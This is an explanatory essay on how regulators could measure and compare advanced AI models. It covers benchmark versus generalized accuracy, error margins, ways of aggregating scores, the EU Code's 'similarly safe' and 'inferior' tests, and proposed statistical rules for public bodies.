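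On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for the most advanced models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, ask a developer to withdraw a model in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to begin with technical talks.

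### Where the guidance runs out

AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. If a model always solves the same five items of a ten-item test and never the other five, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of about 16 points. Regulators usually need generalized accuracy, because attackers aren't limited to the targets in the test.

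NIST recommends that evaluators say whether they are reporting benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. In its analysis of 22 models, some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also shows how to fit a generalized linear mixed model, a relative of item response theory that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from the wider population. When its assumptions hold, this method gives narrower error bars than a plain average.

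The method can also reveal differences that an average hides. A set of models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and spotting logical fallacies. When the models attempted the same question repeatedly, their results were more consistent on the tables than on the fallacies. If the task measures a dangerous ability, less consistent results are more worrying at the same average, because attackers can retry.

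Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises a similar objection to NIST's other document. The Princeton researchers, who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, argue that evaluators should always repeat each task. The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, since a benchmark score counts a badly formatted result and a deleted production database each as one failed item. They say 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks the work, but not when nobody does.

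The International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results and gives no method for combining several tests into a ranking. It suggests that evaluators use 70–80% of the items to tune their prompts and reserve 20–30% for the final score, which keeps them from tuning to the test but makes the score less precise. On a 500-item test, that leaves 100 to 150 items for the final score, and at a score of 50% the standard error rises from 2.2 points to between 4 and 5. The network calls these shares a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small test should probably tune on items from outside it.

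NIST faces the same gap in its own work. In a pilot program, it combined several kinds of evidence about AI systems into an index called CoRIx. NIST lists the weighting of the index's components, and methods for carrying measurement uncertainty through to the final number, as future work. For a weighted average of independent tests, the second part is simple:

standard error of the average = √(Σ wᵢ² × SEᵢ²),

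where wᵢ is a test's weight and SEᵢ its standard error. If four tests have standard errors of 2 points and a fifth, with ten items, has one of 16, their equally weighted average has a standard error of 3.3 points. Without the small test it would be 1 point. Longjohn (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, demonstrated methods for the general problem on a popular set of computer-vision tests.

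### Two comparisons in the EU's Code

Companies that sign the Code must define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's abilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also add a safety margin that allows for weak testing and later improvements. The Code gives no figures for the tiers or the margin, so each company proposes its own, and two companies could set different thresholds for the same ability.

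The Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has been through the full process. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one condition is that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the older model's, within a negligible margin of error.

This condition is close to the dominance test, and it suits a safety decision. Suppose that in the table of models A, B and C, A is the older model, C is the new one, and task 5 tests hacking. C ranks below A by win rate but scores 49 points higher on hacking, so C doesn't qualify, however the tasks are weighted.

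The difficulty is deciding what counts as "negligible". If the new model is exactly as capable as the old one and the developer runs ten independent benchmarks with no margin, luck alone will put it ahead on at least one of them 99.9% of the time. With a margin of two standard errors on each benchmark, it qualifies 79% of the time. A model that is truly better by one standard error on every benchmark would still qualify 18% of the time. For a two-standard-error margin to be as small as one point, each benchmark would need about 4,800 items if the models get different results on 12% of them. The Code allows developers to disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and it calls for a sufficiently wide safety margin in these comparisons, but it doesn't specify how large the gains or the margin can be.

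The Code gives no aggregation rule for a second comparison. It exempts a model from its security commitment, which includes protection against theft, if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. If C were downloadable, A would be inferior to C by average score but superior by win rate. The order of Claude Opus 4.6 and the downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on the rule in the same way. The AI Office could close this gap by interpreting "inferior" as "no better on any relevant test".

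### How official statisticians test a ranking

Statistical agencies faced the same problem when they began to rank countries by combining figures on areas such as health, schooling and technology. A 2008 handbook on these composite indicators, published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends varying the weights, the scaling and the aggregation method, and publishing how much the rankings change.

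In 2010 the UN Development Programme began combining the three components of its Human Development Index with a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one. With that year's figures, the two lowest-ranked countries swap places depending on which mean is used.

| | Health | Education | Income | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
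| Zimbabwe | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Zimbabwe came last of 169 countries because its income score was almost zero, and one score near zero sharply lowers a geometric mean. With an arithmetic mean, its better schooling would have put it ahead of DR Congo.

The handbook recommends analyses that change several choices at once. For the table of A, B and C, an evaluator can draw the five task weights at random, with every possible set of weights equally likely, and rank the models under three rules.

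| Rule | C first | C second | C last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Average after min–max rescaling | 6% | 14% | 80% |
| Win rate | 1% | 19% | 80% |

If the three rules count equally, the choice of rule accounts for about two thirds of the variance in C's rank. The rest comes from the weights, whose effect depends on the rule. A ranks above B in every version. An agency that published this table could confidently rank A above B, apart from sampling noise, but would have to explain any claim about C.

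The analysis also involves arbitrary choices. Some of the random weights would suit few users, and someone has to decide which rules to include. An agency can limit both problems by drawing weights from a range its intended users consider reasonable and leaving out rules that don't suit the decision.

### Requirements for public bodies

Governments could also use the reporting template for labs and leaderboard operators, but a body that can restrict a model or spend public money needs further rules.

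1. Developers should give the regulator every item-level result, in confidence where the items are dangerous. The EU's minimum of five random samples per test helps officials understand what a test looks like but can't verify the scoring. If a grader marks 3% of attempts wrongly, five samples contain no mistake 86% of the time, while 100 samples contain at least one 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so routinely.

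2. Decisions should depend on named tasks and never on an overall rank. A law that restricted the five highest-ranked models would release one of them as soon as a stronger model appeared, although it would be as useful to an attacker as before. A high average shouldn't trigger restrictions either if it comes from mathematics and translation.

3. Every pass mark needs a margin, and the regulator should publish both before testing, along with the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed. It should also decide in advance what happens to a result inside the margin. An official who keeps adding items until the verdict looks right will make more mistakes than the stated error rates suggest.

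4. Agencies should report a lag as a range, with the tests and reference models behind each end. For GLM-5.2 the range would be four to nine months, with the low figure from CAISI's cybersecurity tests and the high one from Epoch AI's general trend line.

5. Evaluators should write the analysis before they see the model. The International Network describes preregistration as approving both the experiments and a draft of the report in advance, and considers it best practice. A draft report forces officials to decide what they would say about each possible result.

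6. In purchasing, the agency should score bids on a fixed scale and run its own trial on work that resembles its own. Items that no bidder has seen are best. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new federal program that tests models on data their developers can't see in advance, starting with models that process images and text.

### Costs and the case for a simple rule

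Running a longer test costs little relative to the importance of the decision it informs. Artificial Analysis recorded a cost of $26.54 per assignment for Claude Fable 5.2, and at that rate running 1,000 items once would cost about $27,000. Writing 1,000 good items is harder, especially for tests that imitate a whole attack on a company network. For such tests, a regulator may have to accept a wide margin of error and rely more on scores for partial progress.

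The paperwork would also burden small developers more than large ones, and the European Commission's Code lets small developers report in less detail. There is still little reason to exempt them from submitting a file of item-level results, which adds little work because the evaluation software has to record each result anyway.

A stronger objection is that all these conditions make the law harder to predict. With one fixed number, a developer knows whether the rule applies to it, an official can't adjust the result to favor a domestic company, and a court can check the decision. The EU's AI Act already uses such a number, presuming that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that count before training, and it isn't subject to test noise.

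The same rule shows how a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it assuming its obligations would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's edition, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold. A pass mark on a test will also become outdated as the items leak or better tools raise every model's score.

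Simple thresholds work best when crossing one leads only to more testing, because a false alarm then does little harm. A ban or a recall needs better evidence, but the procedure can still be short enough to write into law. On the hacking test, the regulator could restrict a model that solves five or more of ten items and clear one that solves two or fewer. A model that solves three or four would take another 90 items and be restricted if it solved at least 42 of the 100. This rule would restrict 92% of models with a true success rate of 50% and 15% of those with a rate of 30%. Restricting every model that solves three or more of the first ten items would catch slightly more of the 50% models, but it would also restrict 62% of the 30% models.
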